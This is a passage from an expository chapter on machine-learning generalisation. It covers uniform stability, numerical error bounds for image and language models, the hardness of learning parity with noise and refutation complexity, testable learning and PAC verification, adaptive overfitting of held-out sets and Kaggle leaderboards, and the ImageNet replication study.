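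But we don't know the average over unseen inputs, so the classical theory instead uses *uniform stability*, the largest change in error that replacing one training example can cause, over all data sets, replacements and inputs. If we reverse the noise in one training example, the classifier gets the reversed copy wrong, with a score of −28. If a different example had replaced the original in training, the score would have been about 4 and the answer right. That one replacement changes the error on this input from 1 to 0. Uniform stability therefore gives no guarantee, and it fails on the same reversed copies as uniform convergence.

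*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* notes that analytical stability bounds are vacuous even for small multi-layer networks. Its computed certificates are tighter, but they bound the expected gap, which may differ from the gap of a particular trained network. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, argues that stability can't fully explain generalisation. In some cases of harmless overfitting, replacing one example changes some predictions considerably but hardly affects the population error.

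### Bounds for image networks

Useful numbers do exist. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, collect earlier results and add their own. The table also includes three of the stand-ins that Bazinet and colleagues tried:

| Data | Method | Upper limit | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2017 | PAC-Bayes, noisy network | about 17% | about 2.5% |
| MNIST, 2021 | PAC-Bayes, noisy network | about 2.3% | about 1.4% |
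| CIFAR10, 2026 | Compressed stand-in | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR10, 2026 | PAC-Bayes stand-in | 28.1% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR10, 2026 | Stand-in trained on a random subset | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR10, 2026 | Göring and colleagues | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2026 | Göring and colleagues | 44.6% | 19.4% |

For comparison, Bazinet and colleagues calculated an error bound of about 4 × 10²¹% for their CIFAR10 network from the sizes of its weights. A method published in 2025 by Khoat Than and Dat Phan, which leaves the network unmodified, gave a bound of 90.6% in their tests, about the error rate of random guessing.

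The progress since then depends heavily on data not used in training. The stand-in in the 17.4% row was trained on a random subset of the images, and its bound comes from testing it on the rest. For the compressed one, Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half the training set, trained it further on the other half, and compressed only what it learned in this second stage, to about 30 bytes. They report that the second stage improved the network little, if at all, so the bound is close to a held-out test of a network trained on half the data.

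Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their method belongs to the held-out tradition. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they find the training images with the most similar values in the network's last internal layer and predict the label by a vote among those images' labels. The bound adds up the error of this vote (5.7% for their best CIFAR10 network), how often the vote differs from the four-part network's prediction (1.8%), and how often that prediction differs from that of the network trained on all five parts (1.2%), plus allowances for chance. Since the fifth part has labels, one could instead test the four-part network on it directly, which would leave two terms to add instead of three.

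### Bounds for language models

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained the first useful bounds for language models with billions of weights after training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. They treat the original model as given, so they only need to describe the change to its weights. With 10,000 training problems, and enough sampled answers to each, a change that takes 100 bits to describe would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and one that takes 10,000 bits would lower it by about 59.

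To get a change that small, they first train a model without the restriction, then train a second one to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and finally round those numbers. The bound still holds because it depends only on the length of the final description, however much searching went into finding it. The small changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the unrestricted ones and kept 84–97% of the performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy the fine-tuned models achieved, and 9–51% above that of the original model. The guarantee assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training problems. If its pretraining text contained them, a short description of the change would be no evidence of generalisation.

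Bounds on a language model's general ability to predict text are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits on the log loss of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Guessing evenly among all the words and word fragments in its vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's loss on the sample was 7.37 bits. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and 6.43 on the sample.

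### With a held-out set at hand

A bound adds nothing to what a good held-out set shows about the size of the error. Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images without their labels to bound the error at 12.4%. With the labels, the measured error of 4.3% gives a limit of about 4.7% at the same 95% confidence, using a simple calculation and without training five extra networks.

The case for bounds is stronger when labels are scarce. A true training-set bound allows all the labelled examples to be used for training, and a disagreement bound can replace some labels with unlabelled inputs, which are usually cheaper. On current figures, however, saving labels in these ways loses a lot of precision.

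Bounds can also help to explain a result. We learn something about what training changed from the fact that a model's improvement at mathematics fits into a very short description. Göring and colleagues used the terms of their bound in a similar way, penalising networks for giving images of the same class similar internal values. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while accuracy on new images collapsed, which is good evidence for their view that this grouping is part of what makes such networks generalise. The experiment still needed a held-out set to show the collapse.

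## A hidden rule that no fast test can tell from noise

Measuring a given rule's error on fresh labelled examples takes moments, even if finding the rule took months, though proving a bound on a network's error can take a lot of work. But an inspector with limited computing time may be unable to tell whether the data meet the assumptions behind a guarantee, or whether the labels follow any rule at all, and therefore whether a much better rule exists than the one measured.

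### A secret parity with a fifth of its labels flipped

When all the labels are correct, a computer needs only a fraction of a second to find a parity function that fits the sample. Each example gives an equation about which positions belong to the set, and the computer solves these equations by elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Suppose instead that the inputs are random 256-bit strings, a secret parity function labels them, and each label then has a 20% chance of being flipped. Recovering the secret set is the problem of *learning parity with noise*.

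After the flips, the secret parity function is wrong on about 20% of the labels. Any other parity function disagrees with the secret one on half of all strings, so it is wrong on half of the labels. On 2,500 examples, the secret function makes about 500 mistakes and any other makes about 1,250. The chance that a particular wrong function makes 750 or fewer is below 2⁻²⁹⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ parity functions, so by the union bound the chance that *any* wrong function makes 750 or fewer mistakes is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

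With unlimited time, an inspector could therefore identify the secret from 2,500 examples. That many examples would also be enough to recognise labels that were coin flips, because it is just as unlikely that any parity function would then make 750 mistakes or fewer. Doubling the number of bits only doubles the number of examples needed.

The hard part is the search. Checking every parity function would take more than 10⁵¹ years, even at a billion billion per second. Elimination works only if every label it uses is correct, and a random set of 256 examples has no wrong labels only about once in 6 × 10²⁴ tries.

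A cleverer method adds examples together. If we add two inputs position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, and add their labels likewise, we get another example of the same parity function. If some inputs add up to a string with a single 1, say in position 5, the sum of their labels shows whether position 5 belongs to the secret set. But the errors in the labels accumulate, so the sum of two labels is right 68% of the time and the sum of eight only 50.8%, and elimination typically adds up more than a hundred.

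In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to keep the sums short. For 256 bits, their method divides the positions into four blocks of 64. It adds pairs of examples that agree on the last block, so that each sum is zero there, and then does the same for two more blocks. The resulting sums of eight examples are zero outside the first block, and a few contain a single 1. A majority vote over tens of thousands of sums with their single 1 in the same position determines whether that position belongs to the set. To keep enough matching examples through all three rounds, the method needs more than 2⁶⁴ examples, or about 18 billion billion.

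For n bits, the time and the number of examples both grow roughly as 2 to the power n/log n, far faster than any polynomial. In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to slightly more than n by making extra ones from random sums, but his method takes even longer. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, report that these two methods are still the best known after more than 20 years.

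Even small cases can be slow if the noise is heavy enough. There are only 67 million parity functions on 26 bits. Yet Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) report that a standard method takes 3.12 days on 64 processor cores when 49.8% of the labels are flipped. They designed small neural networks that are faster on problems with few bits and heavy noise.

A learner that fails on the 256-bit problem might return "always 0". An inspector would correctly measure its error as 50%, but would not know that a rule with an error of 20% exists. If somebody revealed the secret set, the inspector could confirm that rule with a hundred of the labelled examples.

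### Refutation complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best rule in a class can match coin-flip labels, regardless of how long it takes to find that rule. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, define a counterpart with a time limit. They consider a test that receives m labelled examples and has to distinguish two cases:

- Structure: some rule in the class has a population error of at most (1 − δ)/2 on the source of the examples.
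- Noise: the labels are independent coin flips.

*Refutation* is the task of telling these cases apart. The *refutation complexity* of a class, for a given input distribution and running time, is the smallest sample size m at which some test within that running time answers correctly with probability at least two thirds in each case. With unlimited time, it reduces to Rademacher complexity. For the secret parity function, the error is 20%, so δ is 0.6, and 2,500 examples are more than enough for a test with unlimited time. Nobody knows a test that runs in polynomial time, however many examples it gets.

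Kothari and Livni prove that refutation is about as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class, even if no rule in the class is perfect. The learner may return a rule from outside the class.

The easy direction is turning a fast learner into a fast test. Suppose a fast learner finds a rule whose error is within ten percentage points of the best. We run it on part of the sample and try its rule on 100 other examples. In the structure case, where the best error is 20%, the rule has an error of at most 30%. In the noise case, its error on the new labels is 50%, because no rule can predict fresh coin flips. We answer "structure" if the rule makes 40 mistakes or fewer and "noise" otherwise. When the learner succeeds, this answer is wrong less than 3% of the time in either case.

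The same argument works for any δ, but a smaller δ requires a more accurate learner and more examples. A fast learner therefore always gives a fast test, so no fast learner can exist if no fast test does.

"Refutation" also has a stricter meaning, which requires the algorithm to output a proof that no rule in the class does noticeably better than chance. Kothari and colleagues found the first method that does this for parity functions faster than checking every one. It takes about as long as the 2003 method for finding the secret.

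### From a test back to a learner

The converse is more surprising because a test gives only a yes-or-no answer about a whole sample, while a learner must label new inputs.

Suppose a test outputs "structure" at least two thirds of the time on real samples of m examples and at most one third of the time on noise. We take a real sample and replace its labels with coin flips one at a time. After m replacements, the sample is pure noise, so the probability that the test outputs "structure" has fallen by at least 1/3. At some step i, it must fall by at least 1/(3m). This is called a *hybrid argument* because the samples in between are part real and part noise.

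At step i, the test's answer depends slightly on whether example i has its real label or a coin flip, and we can use this to predict the label of a new input:

1. Put the new input in position i, with coin-flip labels before it and real examples after it.
2. Run the test twice, once with each possible label for the new input.
3. If only one of the two labels gives the answer "structure", predict that label. Otherwise toss a coin.

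This prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(3m). For m = 2,500 that is 50.013%, barely better than guessing. We don't know i in advance, but we can try every position and keep the one that does best on fresh examples. *Boosting*, a standard technique, can then combine many of these weak rules into an accurate one.

The conversion multiplies the running time by about m²/ε² and needs about m³/ε² examples, so the two tasks are equally hard only up to polynomial factors. This still means that any proof that a class is hard to learn also proves that a refutation problem is hard. Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had already used the easy direction to prove that classes are hard to learn, and Kothari and Livni conclude that this approach is essentially complete.

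Salil Vadhan independently proved a parallel result in 2017. In his version, some rule in the class fits the real labels perfectly, and the learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs. Kothari and Livni's version allows noise and applies to one input distribution at a time.

### Functions that look random

With parity functions, the noise hides the rule, but a rule can also be hidden when every label is correct. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build families of *pseudorandom functions*. Each function has a short secret key, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no fast test can tell the function from one whose values are all coin flips, even if the test can look up the value at any input.

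Their construction starts from a generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 bits that no fast test can distinguish from random ones. We apply the generator to the 128-bit key and keep the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. Then we apply the generator to that half, choose again by the second bit, and so on. The label is the last bit of the final string. Labelling a 256-bit input takes only 256 steps, yet the key determines a label for all 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

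There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the finite-class bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that any key that fits 1,000 examples gives a rule with a population error of at most 9.2%. The sample therefore contains enough information to predict well. But no fast learner can predict even 60% of new labels correctly, because it could then be used as a fast test to distinguish the function from coin flips, and by assumption no such test exists.

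*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) describes a large square table of bits made by multiplying two thin random tables, then flipping a small share of the entries. If learning parity with noise is hard, no fast test can tell this table from a completely random one.

In the 1984 paper that introduced the theory of efficient learning, Leslie Valiant concluded that if pseudorandom functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn the class of all rules that small circuits can compute.

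Michael Kearns and Valiant extended this in 1989 to simpler classes, including logical formulas and shallow networks of threshold units. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can produce labelled examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each encrypted message with the last bit of the original. The rule behind the labels is "decrypt, then read the last bit". A learner that predicted these labels noticeably better than chance would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant arranged the inputs so that a small formula or a shallow network can decrypt the message, given the key. Learning those classes is therefore at least as hard as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption system.

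### Unproved assumptions

All these hardness results are conditional. If P = NP, which roughly means that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find, then a fast algorithm could find a key that fits the sample. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and even if someone did, we don't know that this would guarantee pseudorandom functions. The results instead assume that particular problems are hard, because attempts to solve them quickly have failed. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on some problems of this kind.

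One of them, *learning with errors*, is like parity with noise but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. Several encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on structured versions of it, in which the equations follow an algebraic pattern that keeps the keys short. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions in about n to the power log n steps. For large n, that is far fewer than cryptographers had thought necessary. But at the sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than older ones and would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

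Anthropic found no faster attack on the unstructured versions. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why the standards did not use them with longer keys. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

CIRG also mentions slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured problems. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles that had supported many other hardness results. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies have restricted access to those findings, so published papers may no longer describe the fastest known attacks.

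CIRG describes no attacks on parity with noise, which lacks the algebraic pattern that Anthropic's algorithm exploits. But researchers have not linked the difficulty of parity with noise to that of a better-understood problem. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a central open question whether the difficulty of random instances follows from the worst-case difficulty of some problem.

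Hardness results also apply to a class as a whole. Some small circuits may compute pseudorandom functions, but this doesn't mean the labels of photographs behave like one. An image network that scores 86% on new photographs has learned some of the structure in their labels.

### Checking the inputs first

Many learning algorithms are fast only if the inputs follow a known distribution. One example involves *half-spaces*, which are rules that add up a weight for each 1 in the input and compare the total with a threshold. Polynomial-time algorithms can find a nearly best half-space when the inputs are uniformly random strings, but under standard assumptions none can do so for every distribution.

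To check that the inputs are uniform, the user needs on the order of 2⁵⁰ examples, about 10¹⁵, for strings of 100 bits. For instance, a source that produces only a random half of all strings looks uniform until strings begin to repeat.

*Testable learning*, which Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by asking for less. A testable learner either returns a rule or rejects the data, and it must meet two conditions with high probability:

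- If it returns a rule, that rule's error is at most ε above the best in the class, whatever the distribution of the inputs.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, it returns a rule.

The learner may therefore accept inputs that aren't uniform, as long as its rule is still good. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, argue that the natural test is whether any rule in a suitable class outputs 1 noticeably more or less often on the data than on uniform strings. For a class of VC dimension d, this takes on the order of d/ε² examples, because uniform convergence makes the observed frequencies reliable for all rules at once. Half-spaces on 100 bits have a VC dimension of 101, so with ε at ten percentage points the test needs roughly 10,000 examples instead of 10¹⁵.

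Comparing the frequencies for every half-space would take too long, so fast testable learners usually check simpler averages. They measure how often each bit is 1, how often each pair of bits agrees, and similar statistics for slightly larger groups. For 100 bits and groups of up to four, there are about 4.1 million averages. If all of them are close to their values for uniform strings, the learner fits a polynomial to the labels and turns it into a rule.

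This method works for half-spaces in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε². When ε is ten percentage points, the exponent is on the order of 100, so the guarantee is only of theoretical interest. For decision trees, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size divided by ε.

For some classes of rules, testable learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. A rule is *monotone* if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes its output from 1 to 0. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, cite results showing that the number of examples needed to learn monotone rules on uniformly random n-bit strings is exponential in roughly √n, whereas testable learning needs a number exponential in n.

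### When the learner may choose the inputs

The secret parity function is hard to find from random examples but easy for a learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels. Suppose the noise is fixed, so asking twice about the same string gives the same label. To find out whether position 5 belongs to the secret set, the learner picks a random string, flips its fifth bit, and compares the two labels. This gives the right answer 68% of the time. With a hundred such pairs for each of the 256 positions, or about 51,000 labels, the learner will very probably recover the whole set.

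Detecting that there is a parity function takes even fewer labels. For random strings x and y, the learner asks for the labels of x, y and their sum. Without noise, the first two labels would always add up to the third. With 20% of labels flipped, they do so 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for purely random labels. Five hundred such triples are enough to distinguish the two cases with an error rate below 1%, whatever the length of the strings.

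Lange and Qiao prove that queries can't speed up testable learning much, though they help in other settings. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, then some ordinary learner that sees only random examples and makes no checks runs in time polynomial in t.

The proof turns the testable learner into a refutation test. In the simplest case, the labels are either coin flips or set exactly by some rule g in the class, where g outputs 1 on half of all strings. We pick a random function f, keep only the examples whose label agrees with f, and answer all the learner's queries using f.

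If the labels are coin flips, each example is kept with probability 1/2 whatever its input, so the remaining inputs are still uniform. The learner must then return a rule, but that rule can't predict f on new inputs, so its error is close to 50%.

If the labels come from g, only inputs where f and g agree survive. These inputs may be far from uniform, and the learner may reject them. If it returns a rule, that rule must have a low error, because g fits all the remaining examples. So we answer "noise" if the learner returns a rule with a high error, and "structure" if it rejects the data or returns a rule with a low error. The queries don't help the learner find g, because every answer comes from f.

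Combining this with Kothari and Livni's conversion from tests to learners gives the theorem. One consequence concerns *juntas*, rules that depend on only k of the n bits. An ordinary learner with queries can find juntas in time 2 to a power proportional to k, times a polynomial in n. But if parity functions of k positions are hard to learn with noise, a testable learner with queries needs time at least about n to a power proportional to k.

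That assumption is plausible but unproved. Trying every set of 10 positions out of 1,000 means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* offers a new approach for low noise rates and reports that earlier algorithms needed at least as many steps as there are sets of half that size, 5 positions, or about 8 × 10¹².

### Checking an untrusted learner

A user who can't find a good rule might get one from somebody with more data or computing power. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification* for this situation. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for Valiant's kind of learning.) A *verifier* with limited resources exchanges messages with a *prover*, a learner it doesn't trust. If the prover is honest, the verifier should end up with a rule nearly as good as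 the best in the class. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, should have little chance of getting the verifier to accept a much worse rule.

Fresh examples alone don't achieve this. Suppose the prover has found the secret parity function, which has an error of 20%, but offers another rule with an error of 40%. The verifier can measure that 40% error accurately and still not know that a better rule exists.

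*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for parity functions on uniform strings. The verifier needs only a fixed number of random examples, however long the strings are, to obtain a parity function whose error is within a small constant of the best one's. Without a prover, a learner needs at least about n labels to single out one of the 2ⁿ parity functions on strings of length n, even with unlimited time. The verifier gets the information it needs to identify a function from the prover and uses its own examples only for checking.

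The verifier first estimates the error of the best parity function without finding out which function it is. The triples of labels for x, y and their sum give a crude estimate, and Gur and colleagues have a more precise method that also uses a number of queries independent of n. The prover then names a parity function, and the verifier accepts it if its measured error is close to the estimate.

The verifier has only random examples, so it must ask the prover for the labels it needs in the first step. It can guard against lies by mixing in inputs whose labels it already knows. Each input looks like a random string on its own, so the prover can't tell which answers the verifier can check. A prover that lies often enough to change the estimate much will probably get caught.

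For juntas, Gur and colleagues' verifier needs a number of examples proportional to 2ᵏ, again regardless of n. They also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing time, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough to verify any class of yes-or-no rules under any distribution of inputs. In the efficient protocols, the honest prover needs to be able to get a label for any input it chooses, so a prover with only random examples would still face the original problem of finding the secret. A rejection shows only that this prover failed to convince the verifier, which could happen whether or not a good rule exists.

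## A held-out set that is consulted a thousand times

A test on labelled examples measures a rule's error if nobody has adjusted the rule to those examples. In practice, people usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again, so each new model depends a little on the held-out labels. This repeated testing is most extreme in competitions. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, the organiser publishes the test inputs, keeps the labels secret and returns a score for every list of predicted labels that a team submits. A public leaderboard ranks the teams by their best scores.

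### A thousand random submissions

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a team can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Here is a slightly stronger version of their method, for a test of 10,000 examples with two possible labels:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, reverse every guess in it, which moves its score above 50%.
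3. For each example, take a majority vote of the 1,000 lists, and submit the result.

The final list will score about 60%. We can see why by starting with a single random list, whose score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the score differs from 50% by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which is 0.4 points. After step 2, an average list is therefore right on 50.4% of the examples.

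Now take one example and count +1 for every list that votes for the correct label and −1 for every list that doesn't. A vote is worth 0.504 − 0.496 = 0.008 on average, or √(2/(πn)) for a test with n examples, and its standard deviation is almost exactly 1. The sum of k independent votes therefore has a mean of k·√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of √k. The majority is right whenever the sum is positive, so the normal approximation gives

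expected score = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.252 and the expected score is 60%.

The team still can't predict anything. Suppose it made its random lists with scrambling rules like the office's, so that the vote also gives an answer for new inputs. On a new input, each rule's answer is a coin flip, whether or not the team reverses it. The majority's answer is therefore also a coin flip, and the population error is 50%.

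Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them. That leaves half as many votes and gives an expected score of 57%. In their simulation, the leaderboard used only 4,000 of 12,000 test labels, and the team did not know which. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but near 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples.

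If the scores are exact, a team can recover every label in the test set. *Generalization in Classification*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, asks how many submissions this would take. About 10,000 are enough here, because the team can change one predicted label at a time and see whether the score goes up or down.

### Questions fixed in advance

The damage comes from choosing the last submission after seeing the earlier scores. If the team simply picks the best of its random lists, it gains very little:

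| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 99.4% |

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to rules fixed before anyone sees a score, as they did to the office's filters. With 95% confidence, 10,000 examples are enough to measure about 10²⁰ such rules simultaneously to within five percentage points. If the team can choose each submission after seeing earlier scores, about 250 submissions are enough to push a score five points too high.

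The union bound still holds if we count every rule the team might have submitted, as before. Each of the thousand scores decides whether the team reverses a list, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. The margin for a class of that size is 19 points, well above the actual inflation of ten points.

An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 measurements and a label set by coin flip. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst keeps a measurement only if it correlates with the label in the same direction on both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then combines the 500 strongest into one classifier, which is over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

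That figure follows from nearly the same formula. About 5% of the measurements, or 500, pass both checks by luck, and their held-out correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations. Combining them gives Φ(1.5 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also use the same data to choose the measurements and judge the result.

### Noisy answers

One remedy is to add random noise to each score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points. A random list's real deviation from 50% is only about half a point, so the team often reverses the wrong lists. The accuracy of the thousand-submission vote falls from 60% to 52.4%, and getting back to 60% takes 17 times as many submissions. For noise with standard deviation σ, the factor is 1 + 4nσ², so the number of submissions this attack needs grows like n² instead of n. The noise also makes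 an honest team's scores less precise.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* adds noise more economically. The analyst may study the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each rule the analyst proposes, the program compares its average score on the two sets:

- If they differ by less than a threshold (itself slightly noisy), the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
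- If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in n, provided that they overfit fewer than about n² times. The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a guarantee that the answers would hardly change if one example in the held-out set were replaced. The analyst therefore can't learn much from the answers about the chance features of the sample.

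In the experiment with coin-flip labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within its four-point threshold of the true 50%. When the experimenters made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experimenters used less noise than their theorem requires, so the experiment supports the method more than the theorem's guarantee.

### The Ladder

The problem is easier for a leaderboard, which only has to report each team's best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of two points, a random list would have to score four standard deviations above 50% to change the published score. More than nine times out of ten, the team in the example would see "50%" a thousand times and could not tell which lists to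 reverse.

The general proof works by limiting how much a team can learn from the leaderboard. With a margin of two points there can be at most about 50 improvements. Recording their times and the new scores takes about 1,400 bits even after a million submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard could reveal a million bits or more. Fewer possible records mean fewer rules that the team might have submitted, and a union bound over those rules limits the error. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k/n)^(1/3) after k submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow like √(k/n). No leaderboard can reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n), even for rules fixed in advance.

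Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams, but it doesn't test how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, since that competition had little of it.

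If each account has its own Ladder, a team can get around it by using many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed in that case grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the board, which requires no assumption about who owns which account.

Fresh data makes such machinery unnecessary. Five hundred new labelled examples would be enough to distinguish the 60% vote from a rule that really is right 60% of the time, with about a 1% chance of confusing them. Kaggle does something similar by keeping part of the test set for a single final ranking. But fresh examples run out quickly if every round needs its own, since 10,000 examples split over 1,000 rounds leaves only ten for each. The textbook recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of a benchmark, demoting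 the old one to a development set.

### The n² limit

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ questions that an analyst chooses one after another. Efficient here means that the running time is polynomial in n, the number of examples, and in the number of bits in each example. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n². Efficient methods based on noise already reach roughly that number, so no other efficient method can do much better.

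Both proofs use *fingerprinting codes*, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films. Each customer's copy carries its own pattern of hidden marks. If several customers mix their copies to disguise the source, the mixture can still be traced to at least one of them.

In the proofs, possible examples replace customers, and each question marks every example 0 or 1 and asks for the average. The answering method has only its n examples, so its answers are like a film mixed from n copies. After about n² questions, Hardt and Ullman's analyst can identify one example in the sample. The analyst leaves that example out of later questions and repeats the process, exposing nearly the whole sample in about n rounds. The analyst can then easily ask a question for which the sample average is a poor estimate of the population average. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that exposes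 the whole sample in a single run of about n² questions.

The analyst encrypts the marks to stop the method from working out those on examples it doesn't hold. The result therefore assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The pseudorandom functions of the previous section exist exactly when one-way functions do. A method with unlimited computing time can answer exponentially many questions, but not if each example has on the order of n² bits or more.

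The analyst in these proofs knows the true distribution and is trying to break the method. An ordinary researcher does neither, so the limit rules out a universal guarantee, but we can infer little from it about how normal use affects a test set.

### ImageNet, rebuilt

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, well beyond the sampling error of about one point.

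At first sight this looks like a decade of overfitting to the test. But if later models had owed their gains to the old test images, those gains should have shrunk on the new ones, and they didn't:

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |

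On ImageNet, the best model beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR10 figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model near 100% has little room to fall. The best CIFAR10 model's error rate almost tripled, while the random-features model's less than doubled. The ranking of the models, which is stronger evidence, hardly changed on either data set, so researchers who spent a decade choosing models by their scores on the old images had mostly chosen the right ones.

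Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. They had asked at least ten paid annotators whether each candidate image showed the object on its label. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they chose images to match the originals on the share of annotators who said yes, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the images with the highest shares. They also acknowledged that reuse might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

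Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching step. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, so some of the many poor images in the candidate pool matched good ImageNet images by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look the same as two-headed coins until someone flips them again.

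When 40 new annotators judged each image, they said yes 85.2% of the time for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, although the first measurement had put the replacements slightly ahead. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues were left with only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The replication was meant to look for the effects of reusing data, but it had used the same measurements to choose its images and to check that choice.

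### Why reuse did so little harm

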